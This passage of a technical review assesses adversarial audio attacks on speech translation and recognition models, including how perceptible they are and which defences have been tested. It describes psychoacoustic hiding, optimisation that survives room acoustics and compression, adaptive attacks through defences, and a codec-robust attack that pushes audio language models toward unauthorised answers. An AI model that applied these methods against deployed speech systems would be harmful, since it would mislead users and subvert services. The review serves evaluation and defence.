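Earlier attacks on speech recognition limited the perturbation's amplitude to much less than 0.1 of full scale. *WaveGuard* (2021), a paper on defences, gives limits of 400 for Qin and colleagues and 100 for Carlini and Wagner, which are about 0.012 and 0.003 of full scale in 16-bit audio. It calls a limit of 500, or about 0.015, "fairly perceptible". A limit of 0.1 allows more than six times that amplitude.

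### What the automatic measures found

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) is an algorithm that compares a processed recording with the original and predicts how listeners would rate its quality. Scores range from about 1 (very poor) to about 4.5 (best). Liu and colleagues don't state which version of the scale they used.

They also measured speaker similarity, the cosine similarity between embeddings of the voices in two recordings. They calculated it once with a general-purpose encoder and once with Seamless's own speaker encoder. The table shows the averages for attacks on Seamless Large with English as the only attack language, next to those for random noise of the same strength.

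| Budget | PESQ: attack | PESQ: noise | General encoder: attack | General encoder: noise | Seamless encoder: attack | Seamless encoder: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 2.37 | 2.66 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

A PESQ score of 1.4 is very hard to reconcile with "imperceptible", and even 2.4 suggests a clear loss of quality. Adding attack languages lowers the score only slightly. With four languages, PESQ was 1.38 at a budget of 0.1 and 2.30 at 0.01.

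Liu and colleagues conclude that their perturbations sound better than random noise of the same strength. On PESQ, the two score nearly the same at a budget of 0.1, and the attack scores worse at 0.01 for every set of attack languages. The attack is clearly better only on the similarity score from Seamless's encoder, which is weak evidence about human hearing. Liu and colleagues attribute this advantage to their filter, which implies that the random noise was unfiltered. Passing the noise through the same filter would test this explanation.

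PESQ isn't conclusive either, because engineers designed it for telephone networks and codecs. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) found that such measures generally track the amount of distortion, but cautioned that nobody knows how closely they match human hearing. For music, *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) compared existing measures with the judgements of 200 volunteers and concluded that a better one was needed.

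Some newer measures predict listeners' ratings without the original recording. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), on attacks against speech recognition, argues that its changes to the audio are hard to notice, based on one of these measures, DNS-MOS, and a spectrogram correlation of 0.97 for a single example. But *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) showed that perturbations can fool quality predictors too, so a good predicted rating for adversarial audio needs checking with real listeners.

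### What listeners rated

The claim that nobody notices a change is easy to confuse with the claims that people can still understand the speech and that generated music sounds harmless. An interview with static in the background, for example, is easy to understand, but listeners still hear the static.

Liu and colleagues asked 20 people to rate altered speech and generated music from 1 to 5. The average of such ratings is called a mean opinion score. The speech scale mostly measures how well people can understand the speech. A 3 means the content is understandable, and a 4 means the audio is clear with at most minor defects. Speech could therefore score 4 even if every listener heard the perturbation.

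The ratings fell as the budget rose, but the altered speech scored better than speech with white noise of the same energy, especially at larger budgets. Liu and colleagues conclude that most perturbations at a budget of 0.1 don't significantly affect how people perceive the content. This is a claim about intelligibility, and it is much more believable than a claim that the perturbations are imperceptible. They plot the ratings but don't state the averages.

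For music, the scale measures annoyance, from "completely intolerable" at 1 to "no noticeable impact felt" at 5. Listeners hear the music, although Liu and colleagues interpret the high ratings as proof that it is imperceptible. The ratings suggest that it is pleasant enough to pass as ordinary music. The comparison with white noise adds little, because white noise with the energy of a whole piece of music is a loud hiss. Ordinary music from the same generator, with the same written description, would be a much better comparison.

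Wu and colleagues tested their untranslation attack on 30 English speakers aged 20 to 35. Each person rated five original and five altered clips without knowing the purpose of the study. No one heard both versions of the same clip, so, like a viewer, they had no original to compare with. The average rating was 3.18 for the altered clips and 3.62 for the originals.

Wu and colleagues consider this difference acceptable because such ratings vary a lot. But most of that variation averages out over 150 ratings per group. Wu and colleagues don't report the standard deviation of the ratings, but if it were one point, the gap of 0.44 would be almost four times its standard error. This somewhat overstates the certainty, because ratings by the same person aren't independent. Still, the altered clips probably sounded worse.

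The cause is less clear, because the altered clips also contain the attack's added background music. Listeners may have marked them down for the music rather than for the optimised changes. Having listeners rate the same speech with unoptimised music would separate the two effects. The originals' modest score also suggests they weren't very clean, and noise already in a recording can hide a perturbation.

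### Asking listeners to detect the attack

To find out whether listeners notice an attack, researchers have to ask them directly, because a rating doesn't measure this. A listener may hear a faint hiss and still give a 5, or give a 3 because the speaker mumbles.

Qin and colleagues ran a listening test of attacks on speech recognition with 80 people recruited online, and excluded three for failing control questions. Each person wore headphones, could replay the clips, and answered one of three questions about 20 examples. The test used Carlini and Wagner's attack as a comparison.

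| Question | No alteration | Qin and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which of these two clips is the original? (correct) | 50% (chance) | 66% | 82% |
| Are these two clips identical? (yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

Whether listeners notice the attack depends heavily on what they are asked. Listeners who heard only one clip reported noise in Qin and colleagues' altered audio about as often as in clean audio. When listeners could compare both versions, they picked the original 66% of the time. If they guessed whenever they couldn't hear a difference, they heard one in about a third of the comparisons.

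The last column is evidence against the claim that perturbations with a budget of 0.1 are imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations on DeepSpeech were on average 31 decibels quieter than the recordings, but two-thirds of listeners heard noise when Qin and colleagues used the same attack on Lingvo. Most people would very probably notice a perturbation nearly as strong as the speech.

Listeners can also notice a sound without understanding it. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), 25 people per clip said whether they heard anything abnormal, then whether they heard words, and then which of eight phrases the clip contained. For five of the six clips, only one or two people chose the attacker's phrase, fewer than the three or so expected from guessing. This shows that the phrase was hidden, but it isn't enough to support the paper's conclusion that the audio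 was "almost unnoticeable". A viewer who hears noise and reads a false subtitle could become suspicious without making out the attacker's sentence.

A listening test for speech translation attacks could start by playing single clips and asking whether anything sounds unusual. The clips would include originals, altered versions at several perturbation budgets, and originals with random noise filtered to the same frequency band. Direct comparisons should come later, because practice and contrast affect the answers. In Qin and colleagues' test, listeners became about 3% better at spotting altered clips in the second half. In another round, where many clips were obviously noisy, people reported noise in only 6% of the clean clips instead of 19%.

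An ABX test could follow, in which people hear an original A, an altered version B and an unlabelled clip X, then decide whether X is A or B. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022) calls human tests like this the most direct measure of imperceptibility. If 20 people made 20 decisions each and heard no difference, the group would usually get between 45% and 55% right. The music test could use the same procedure, with ordinary generated music instead of original speech.

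If the test also asks whether two clips are identical, some pairs must be identical. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* gave 35 people 30 pairs, nine of which were two identical clips. Every pair in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) contained an original and an altered version, so someone who always answered "different" would have been right every time. Its survey also displayed a small picture of each sound, which might have given listeners a visual clue.

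A rating test can also reveal audible changes if it includes a hidden original. *Dompteur* (2021) used a test of this kind, MUSHRA, in which people rate several versions of a sound without knowing which is the original. If they consistently rate the altered version lower than the original, they can hear a difference.

### Hiding a perturbation under the speech

Limiting the amplitude is a crude way to hide a perturbation, because people don't hear all quiet sounds equally well. A loud tone can make a weaker one at a nearby frequency inaudible, an effect called masking. Psychoacoustic hiding places the perturbation where the speech masks it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used this technique against Kaldi, a speech recognition system that was only partly neural.

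Qin and colleagues divide the recording into short overlapping windows and measure the energy at each frequency. They find the strong peaks and calculate how loud another sound could be near each peak without a listener hearing it. Combining these limits with the quietest sound a person can hear in silence gives a masking threshold $\theta_x(k)$ for every frequency *k*. If $\bar p_\delta(k)$ is the perturbation's level at that frequency, the extra loss for a window with *K* frequencies is

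$$\ell_\theta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\max\{\bar p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\}$$

Suppose there are only two frequencies, with thresholds of 50 and 20 decibels, and the perturbation reaches 45 and 30. The first is below its threshold and adds nothing to the loss. The second is 10 decibels above its threshold, so the loss, averaged over the two frequencies, is 10/2 = 5. The search can reduce this loss by moving energy from the second frequency to the first, even though the perturbation is already louder there.

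Minimising this loss from the start was difficult, so Qin and colleagues began with an ordinary attack under an amplitude limit, then removed the limit and pushed the perturbation below the masking threshold. They gave the masking loss more weight when the model still output the target, and less when it didn't.

Neither translation study used a masking threshold. Liu and colleagues' filter keeps the same frequency band throughout, whereas a masking threshold changes with the speech and drops sharply in pauses. Using one might make an attack on Seamless less noticeable, but Qin and colleagues' results on Lingvo don't show how often such an attack would succeed.

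Even with masking, there is a trade-off between sound quality and attack success. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) tested masking with different limits on the perturbation in attacks on systems that clean up noisy speech. At the tightest limit, the altered input had a predicted quality of 4.59, but the output had a word error rate of 117% when measured against the attacker's sentence. At a looser limit, the error rate fell to 20% and the quality to 3.19.

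### Hiding it in a room

Masking is harder over the air because the perturbation also has to work despite echoes. In Qin and colleagues' tests in simulated rooms, masking reduced the attack's rate of reaching its exact target from 63% to 50%, and the share of altered clips in which listeners heard noise from 100% to 83%.

In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) optimised each sound in more than 700 simulated rooms at once, then played it through a portable loudspeaker and recorded it with a laptop. The search began with no weight on masking and raised the weight each time the attack succeeded in all the simulated rooms. The table compares weights of 0 and 0.15, using ten playbacks of one sound per setting.

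| Simulated during optimisation | Exact matches, 0 and 0.15 | Word error rate, 0 and 0.15 | Hours of computing, 0 and 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, device frequencies and time shifts | 0, 4 | 44%, 9% | 1.0, 11.5 |
| No device frequencies | 0, 2 | 45%, 20% | 1.4, 8.2 |
| No time shifts | 0, 1 | 83%, 24% | 0.5, 5.0 |
| No rooms | 0, 0 | 86%, 87% | 0.3, 1.1 |

The error rate fell sharply with masking in three of the four comparisons, although Protopopov expected masking to make the attack less effective. The longer search may explain this better than the masking. Reaching a weight of 0.15 took about four to twelve times as long, and the sound had to succeed in all the simulated conditions again after each increase in the weight. Running the search for equally long without masking would test this. Qin and colleagues' results are better evidence that hiding a perturbation makes an attack somewhat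 less successful, though they come only from simulation.

The sounds were also still audible. Protopopov, who reports no listening test, says that a higher weight made them less noticeable but that they still came across as noise. He aimed for a weight of 1 but gave up because the number of iterations grew exponentially, and 10,000 iterations took just over two days.

Generated music avoids much of this difficulty because it can be loud without seeming suspicious. To find out whether people in a meeting would accept it as background music, researchers would need a different listening test, in which they play it during a meeting and ask participants afterwards what they noticed.

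## What defences have been tested

Liu's team and Wu's team mostly tested simple ways of processing the audio before it reaches the model. These defences often stop the attack, but the translation may still be wrong. Neither team tested them against an attacker who prepares for them.

### Processing the audio first

Liu and colleagues applied five kinds of processing to their generated music and to the recordings they had altered to attack Seamless Large, with English output and a budget of 0.1. The table shows how many attacks still succeeded. For the altered recordings, it also shows the average similarity (ESIM) of the outputs to the attacker's sentence and to the original one.

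| Processing | Altered recordings | Similarity to target | Similarity to original | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52/60 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 9/10 |
| Noise 64 dB below the signal | 45/60 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 7/10 |
| Low-pass filter at 6 kHz | 35/60 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 8/10 |
| MP3 at 64 kilobits per second | 27/60 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 8/10 |
| Resampling to 12 kHz | 21/60 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 4/10 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 12/60 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 4/10 |

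Quantisation here rounds every sample to one of 256 levels, instead of the 65,536 in 16-bit audio. It stopped the most attacks on altered recordings, but it also changed the audio far more than the added noise did. For speech with an average amplitude of 0.05, noise 64 decibels weaker is about as large as the smallest step in 16-bit audio. The error from rounding to 256 levels is about 70 times larger than that noise. The results therefore don't show that rounding works better than noise of the same strength.

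It is more surprising that such faint noise stopped any attacks. The search stops as soon as the output matches the target, so some target words probably score only slightly higher than the alternatives, and a tiny change can reverse that order.

The low-pass filter also suggests that these attacks are fragile. The perturbation lies between 1 and 4 kHz, so a filter that removes everything above 6 kHz should leave it almost untouched and mainly change the speech around it. Yet a third of the previously successful attacks failed. Resampling to 12 kHz removes roughly the same frequencies but stopped 14 more attacks. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference, which may come from how sharply each method cuts off the high frequencies.

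After most types of processing, a larger share of the successful attacks still worked with music than with altered speech, but with ten pieces per setting, this difference could easily be due to chance.

### The right translation does not come back

A defence should recover the original sentence as well as block the attacker's. 8-bit quantisation cut the number of successful attacks from 52 to 12, but the outputs' average similarity to the original sentence was still only 0.14, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means an exact match.

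The defence has therefore turned an integrity failure into an availability failure, because the attacker can't choose the sentence but the viewer still can't read what the speaker said. Even this may be too optimistic, since a viewer will suspect a fault if the output is gibberish but may believe a fluent sentence that is neither the speaker's nor the attacker's. Liu and colleagues don't publish these outputs.

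The original meaning may stay lost for at least three reasons: the processing may damage the speech, the perturbation may be loud enough to drown it out, or what remains of the perturbation may still mislead the model. Translating clean recordings after the same processing would test the first explanation, and translating speech with equally loud random noise would test the second, but Liu and colleagues report neither control. They also tested only the budget of 0.1, where the perturbation can be nearly as strong as the speech. A defence might restore more of the meaning at 0.01.

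They conclude that resisting these attacks is feasible if the drawbacks don't matter, but acknowledge that processing doesn't fully restore the speech. Calling resistance feasible is too generous, because these defences leave most users without a correct translation.

### Filters and purification against untranslation

Wu and colleagues tested a wider range of processing against their untranslation attack, which makes the model write in the speaker's language. The table shows how many attacks still worked in a selection of their tests.

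| Processing | Altered recordings | Universal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything below 6 kHz | 81% | 93% |
| Keep everything below 1 kHz | 68% | 89% |
| Keep everything above 1 kHz | 76% | 96% |
| Keep 0.25 to 1 kHz | 46% | 54% |
| Keep 1 to 4 kHz | 56% | 95% |
| Quantisation, setting 256 | 84% | 90% |
| Quantisation, setting 512 | 59% | 67% |
| MP3 compression | 48% | 78% |
| Diffusion purification | 15% | 30% |

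Filtering is a poor defence against these attacks. Removing everything above 1 kHz leaves speech very muffled and removes much of what distinguishes consonants, yet two-thirds of the altered recordings still went untranslated. The universal signal was more robust in every test, probably because it is much louder and the attacker trains it on many recordings.

Wu and colleagues describe their quantisation settings, 256 and 512, as the number of levels. But 512 stopped more attacks than 256, which is odd because more levels should change the audio less. The numbers may instead be the size of each step in 16-bit audio, in which case 512 would leave only 128 levels. A setting of 256 means 8-bit audio on either reading.

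This allows a rough comparison with the chosen-sentence attack, for which only 12 of 52 successes (23%) remained after 8-bit quantisation, compared with 84% for untranslation. Untranslation survived more often even though the optimised part of its perturbation was at most 0.01, little more than one step of 8-bit audio, while the other attack could use ten times as much. This is probably because untranslation only has to change the language of the first few words, whereas a chosen sentence needs every word to be right. But the two studies used different models and recordings, and MP3 compression stopped about half of the attacks in both.

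Diffusion purification was the most effective defence. It adds random noise to the recording to bury the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and recover clean audio. Wu and colleagues used an existing system called WavePurifier, which took an average of 39 seconds to process clips about 7.5 seconds long, compared with one second to translate them.

Purifying an hour of speech would take a little over five hours on one machine, which rules it out for live translation on similar hardware. It is less clearly impractical for uploaded videos, since a platform could split the work between several machines, purify each recording once, and reuse the result for every viewer and output language.

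Wu and colleagues don't report how well the model translates purified speech, so the translation may still be bad even when the attack no longer counts as a success. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence from speech recognition. They applied defences, including a similar purifier called AudioPure, to English speech carrying either random noise or their attack on speech tokenizers, then measured the VibeVoice recogniser's word error rate.

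| Defence | Speech with random noise | Speech with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 103.9% |
| Denoiser | 1.7% | 42.9% |
| DeepFilterNet3 | 1.1% | 37.8% |
| Resampling | 5.3% | 55.8% |
| Quantisation | 3.0% | 73.4% |
| AudioPure | 8.7% | 21.6% |
| Changing the speed | 57.5% | 89.9% |

Denoiser and DeepFilterNet3, neural networks that clean up noisy speech, removed most of the harm from random noise but left the recogniser with about two errors for every five words of attacked speech. AudioPure worked better against the attack but more than doubled the errors on speech with random noise, so a service that used it on all speech would probably make some ordinary translations worse. Changing the speed is a poor defence because it ruins unattacked speech.

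### Blocking words in the wrong language

Token masking is a more direct way to stop untranslation. Suppose a viewer has asked for German, and the altered audio gives "It" a probability of 0.75, "This" 0.20 and the correct German "Es" 0.05. Masking sets the probability of every English token to zero, so the decoder picks "Es". In this case, masking would restore the translation as well as stop the attack.

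Wu and colleagues consider masking impractical and don't test it. One problem is that many tokens are word pieces that several languages share. For example, "die" is an English verb but also one of the most common German articles, so blocking it would ruin ordinary German. Good translations also contain foreign words. A German subtitle may need an English film title, a company name or a term with no German equivalent.

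The first problem is serious for Seamless, whose languages share one large vocabulary. It should be smaller for Canary, which has separate tokens for each language. A maintainer could restrict Canary to its German tokens, although the decoder might still spell English words with them.

A service could also run a language classifier on the finished text, without changing the decoder. Wu and colleagues counted successful attacks with such a classifier, so it should recognise most of them. The service could then warn the viewer or retry the translation with processed audio. The classifier would sometimes misjudge names and quotations, and it wouldn't catch attacks that produce a sentence chosen by the attacker, because that sentence is in the language the viewer asked for.

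### An attacker who prepares for the defence

In all the defence tests on translation, the attacker made the audio without taking the processing into account. An adaptive attacker knows or guesses the defence and includes it in the search. If *T* is the processing and the service picks its settings at random, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\mathcal{L}(T(x+\delta))\big]$$

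where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss for the target sentence. Suppose the target word scores 0.1 higher than its closest competitor, and rounding the audio costs it 0.3. The attack fails. An adaptive attacker measures the score after rounding and continues until the target word leads there too.

A test without an attacker who adapts to the defence measures how well it works against people who don't know about it. That has some value, since not every attacker will adapt, but the defence can become much less effective once it is public. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could optimise through the processing they tested.

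One defence is to compress the audio. Several studies found that this removes adversarial perturbations from speech, because a codec (a method for compressing audio) discards detail that listeners barely notice. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) then presented an attack designed to survive compression. The attack assumes white-box access and targets language models that accept audio, such as a banking assistant that the attacker wants to give an unauthorised answer.

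The attack changes the recording in a neural codec's compressed representation instead of changing the sound directly. While searching for a perturbation, it also passes the audio through Opus, a common codec for calls and voice messages, at varying levels of compression. The perturbation therefore tends to consist of sounds that codecs keep.

On Qwen2-Audio, the attack succeeded for 80% of 50 spoken requests after Opus compression at 64 kilobits per second and 88% at 128. It also succeeded for 74 to 90% after MP3 compression, which the search had never used. A defender therefore can't rely on switching to another codec, although AAC reduced the success rate on this model to 2%. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the success rate with AAC was 54 to 66% for the same kind of speech.

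Roh and colleagues repeated one of their music tests without including compression in the search, to see how much preparing for it matters. The attack then always worked on uncompressed audio but never after Opus compression at 32 kilobits per second or less. With compression included in the search, the success rate reached up to 60% at those bitrates. Testing the defence only against the unprepared attack would therefore have made it look completely effective at those bitrates.

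They also prepared an ordinary waveform attack for Opus in the same way, and it never exceeded 26%. They attribute the difference to the compressed representation. This is plausible, but the waveform attack did no better at 192 kilobits per second than at 128, and only slightly better than at 64. If compression had been the main obstacle, lighter compression should have helped more. The waveform search may have been weak from the start. Either way, testing a defence with a weak adaptive attack can also overstate its protection.

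These attacks were also loud, with a perturbation about half the amplitude of the original recording in the comparison on Qwen2-Audio. A perturbation made for one model didn't work on the others. Nobody appears to have tried the method on speech translation.

The closest equivalent for translation is the music that Liu and colleagues prepared for loudspeakers. They simulated room acoustics while optimising the music, and 56% of the playbacks succeeded, so attacks on these models can be optimised to survive distortion. Including diffusion purification would be harder because it is slow. At 39 seconds per clip, purification alone would add more than five hours to a 500-step optimisation, which is too long for a live attack but feasible for someone preparing a single video.

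### Training a more robust model

Processing the audio leaves the model unchanged. A developer could instead train the model on difficult audio paired with the correct translation, so that it learns to translate correctly despite the disturbance.

*Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) is the best example for speech translation, but it addresses a different problem, which is helping models cope with grammatical endings that non-native speakers often get wrong, as in "you bring us happy" instead of "happiness". The researchers changed the endings of nouns, verbs and adjectives in written sentences to those that harmed the translation most, then had a synthesiser read the sentences aloud. With the same synthesiser reading both versions, a standard model's English-to-German BLEU score fell from 25.3 on the correct sentences to 14.4 on the altered ones.

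One defence uses faulty text in training, because generating enough faulty speech takes a lot of computing time. The model first learns to represent a spoken word and its written form in nearly the same way. Training then replaces some of the spoken words' representations with those of wrongly inflected written words, and teaches the model to produce the correct translation anyway.

Averaged over four language pairs, this raised BLEU by 3.4 points on speech with faulty endings. It lowered BLEU by about 0.9 points on the original test recordings, compared with the standard model. Training on synthetic faulty speech gained another 1.4 points on the faulty endings but lost 3.6 on the original recordings.

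There is little reason to expect this training to stop an attack from putting "Are you insane?" in the subtitles. A wrong ending still sounds like ordinary speech, whereas an optimised perturbation can produce features that no sentence would. Issam and colleagues also keep the speech encoder fixed during the final training stage, so this stage, which is meant to add robustness, can't make the encoder less sensitive to noise. They don't claim otherwise, and they use "adversarial" to refer to the choice of endings.

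Zhang and colleagues trained against optimised noise, though not for translation, to build a more robust speech tokenizer called ROSETok. They first trained it on almost 97,000 hours of English and Chinese speech. It learned to reconstruct clean recordings from noisy ones while keeping its features close to those that Whisper computes from clean speech. They then trained it further on 2,000 recordings altered by their own attack.

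To test it, they connected several tokenizers to a small language model that had to understand spoken commands. Higher scores are better.

| Tokenizer | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XY-Tokenizer | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| StableToken | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok, first stage only | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, both stages | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

StableToken handles random noise very well but still fails under the attack, so a good score with random noise is weak evidence of security. ROSETok improves the score by a large margin, with little loss in performance on clean speech. However, it was tested with the same attack used in its second training stage. That attack finds its perturbations using other models' encoders, so nobody has yet attacked ROSETok using its own gradients. A white-box attacker would use them, and the score could fall well below 77.9.

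It is an open question whether similar training would protect Seamless or Canary, because recognising a command, such as a request to turn on the lights, requires much less detail than translating a sentence.

### Detecting an attack

A service could also try to recognise adversarial audio and refuse to translate it. *WaveGuard* proposed a simple check for speech recognition: process the audio and see whether the transcript changes. The results for translation suggest that this check would catch many chosen sentences, because most of them disappear after 8-bit quantisation. It would miss most untranslation attacks, which survive quantisation, but the language classifier should catch those. An adaptive attacker could try to make the output the same before and after processing.

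In *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, Zeng and colleagues (2018) compared the transcripts of several speech recognisers. An attack made for one recogniser rarely produced the same text on another, so disagreement between the transcripts was a sign of an attack. They report a detection accuracy of 99.88%.

Even a detector with a low false-positive rate would raise many false alarms if attacks were rare. If it wrongly flagged 0.12% of ordinary clips, and one clip in 10,000 were adversarial, it would raise about twelve false alarms for every real attack.

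The method also relies on attacks not transferring. The newer transferable attacks don't necessarily defeat it, because the transcripts still differ if each recogniser makes different mistakes. The attacker would have to make every recogniser output the same wrong sentence. *Muting Whisper* (2024), which describes an attack that stops Whisper from transcribing, suggests using several diverse models as a future defence. But it reports that one sound can work on several Whisper models if the attacker trains it on all of them. Someone with the weights of both Seamless and Canary could try this on those two models.

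Comparing translations is harder than comparing transcripts because two good translators often choose different words. The service would need a similarity score and a threshold, and would have to measure how often that threshold rejects normal speech. Running a second translator would still take far less time than purification. *Muting Whisper* notes that deployed speech recognition systems very rarely use adversarial detection, and nobody appears to have tested a detector on speech translation.

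### Guarantees against any small perturbation

A certified defence guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result, which avoids the problem of adaptive attackers. The main method is randomised smoothing. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) describes the basic version, which adds random noise to a classifier's input and chooses the answer the classifier is most likely to give.

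A sentence isn't a single label, so *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) turns the output into a yes-or-no question: is the transcript close enough to a particular sentence? If the answer is yes with probability *p* when the noise has standard deviation σ, then it remains the most likely answer for every perturbation whose total size is below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(1-p)\big)$$

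$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared samples. With σ = 0.01 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 0.023.

The attacks on translation are much larger than that. A perturbation with a budget of 0.01 might have an average amplitude of 0.0035, which is typical of evenly spread noise after the filter. Over three seconds, or 48,000 samples, its total size would be about 0.77, which is 33 times the guaranteed limit. To cover it with the same *p*, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.33, which is more than six times the average amplitude of the speech in the earlier example and would make the speech impossible to translate.

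The formula could apply to translation if the yes-or-no question compared meanings instead of words. For speech recognition, *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* combines the transcripts of several noisy copies by a word-by-word vote. Choosing the output sentence would be harder in translation because several correct translations may use different words in a different order. Nobody appears to have published such a guarantee for speech translation.

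Anyone who applies randomized smoothing to speech translation will have to state where they add the noise. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) points out that adding it to the waveform, to the features or after further processing leads to different guarantees. A guarantee that covers changes to the encoder's features, for example, doesn't directly establish how large a change to the recording a translation service can withstand.
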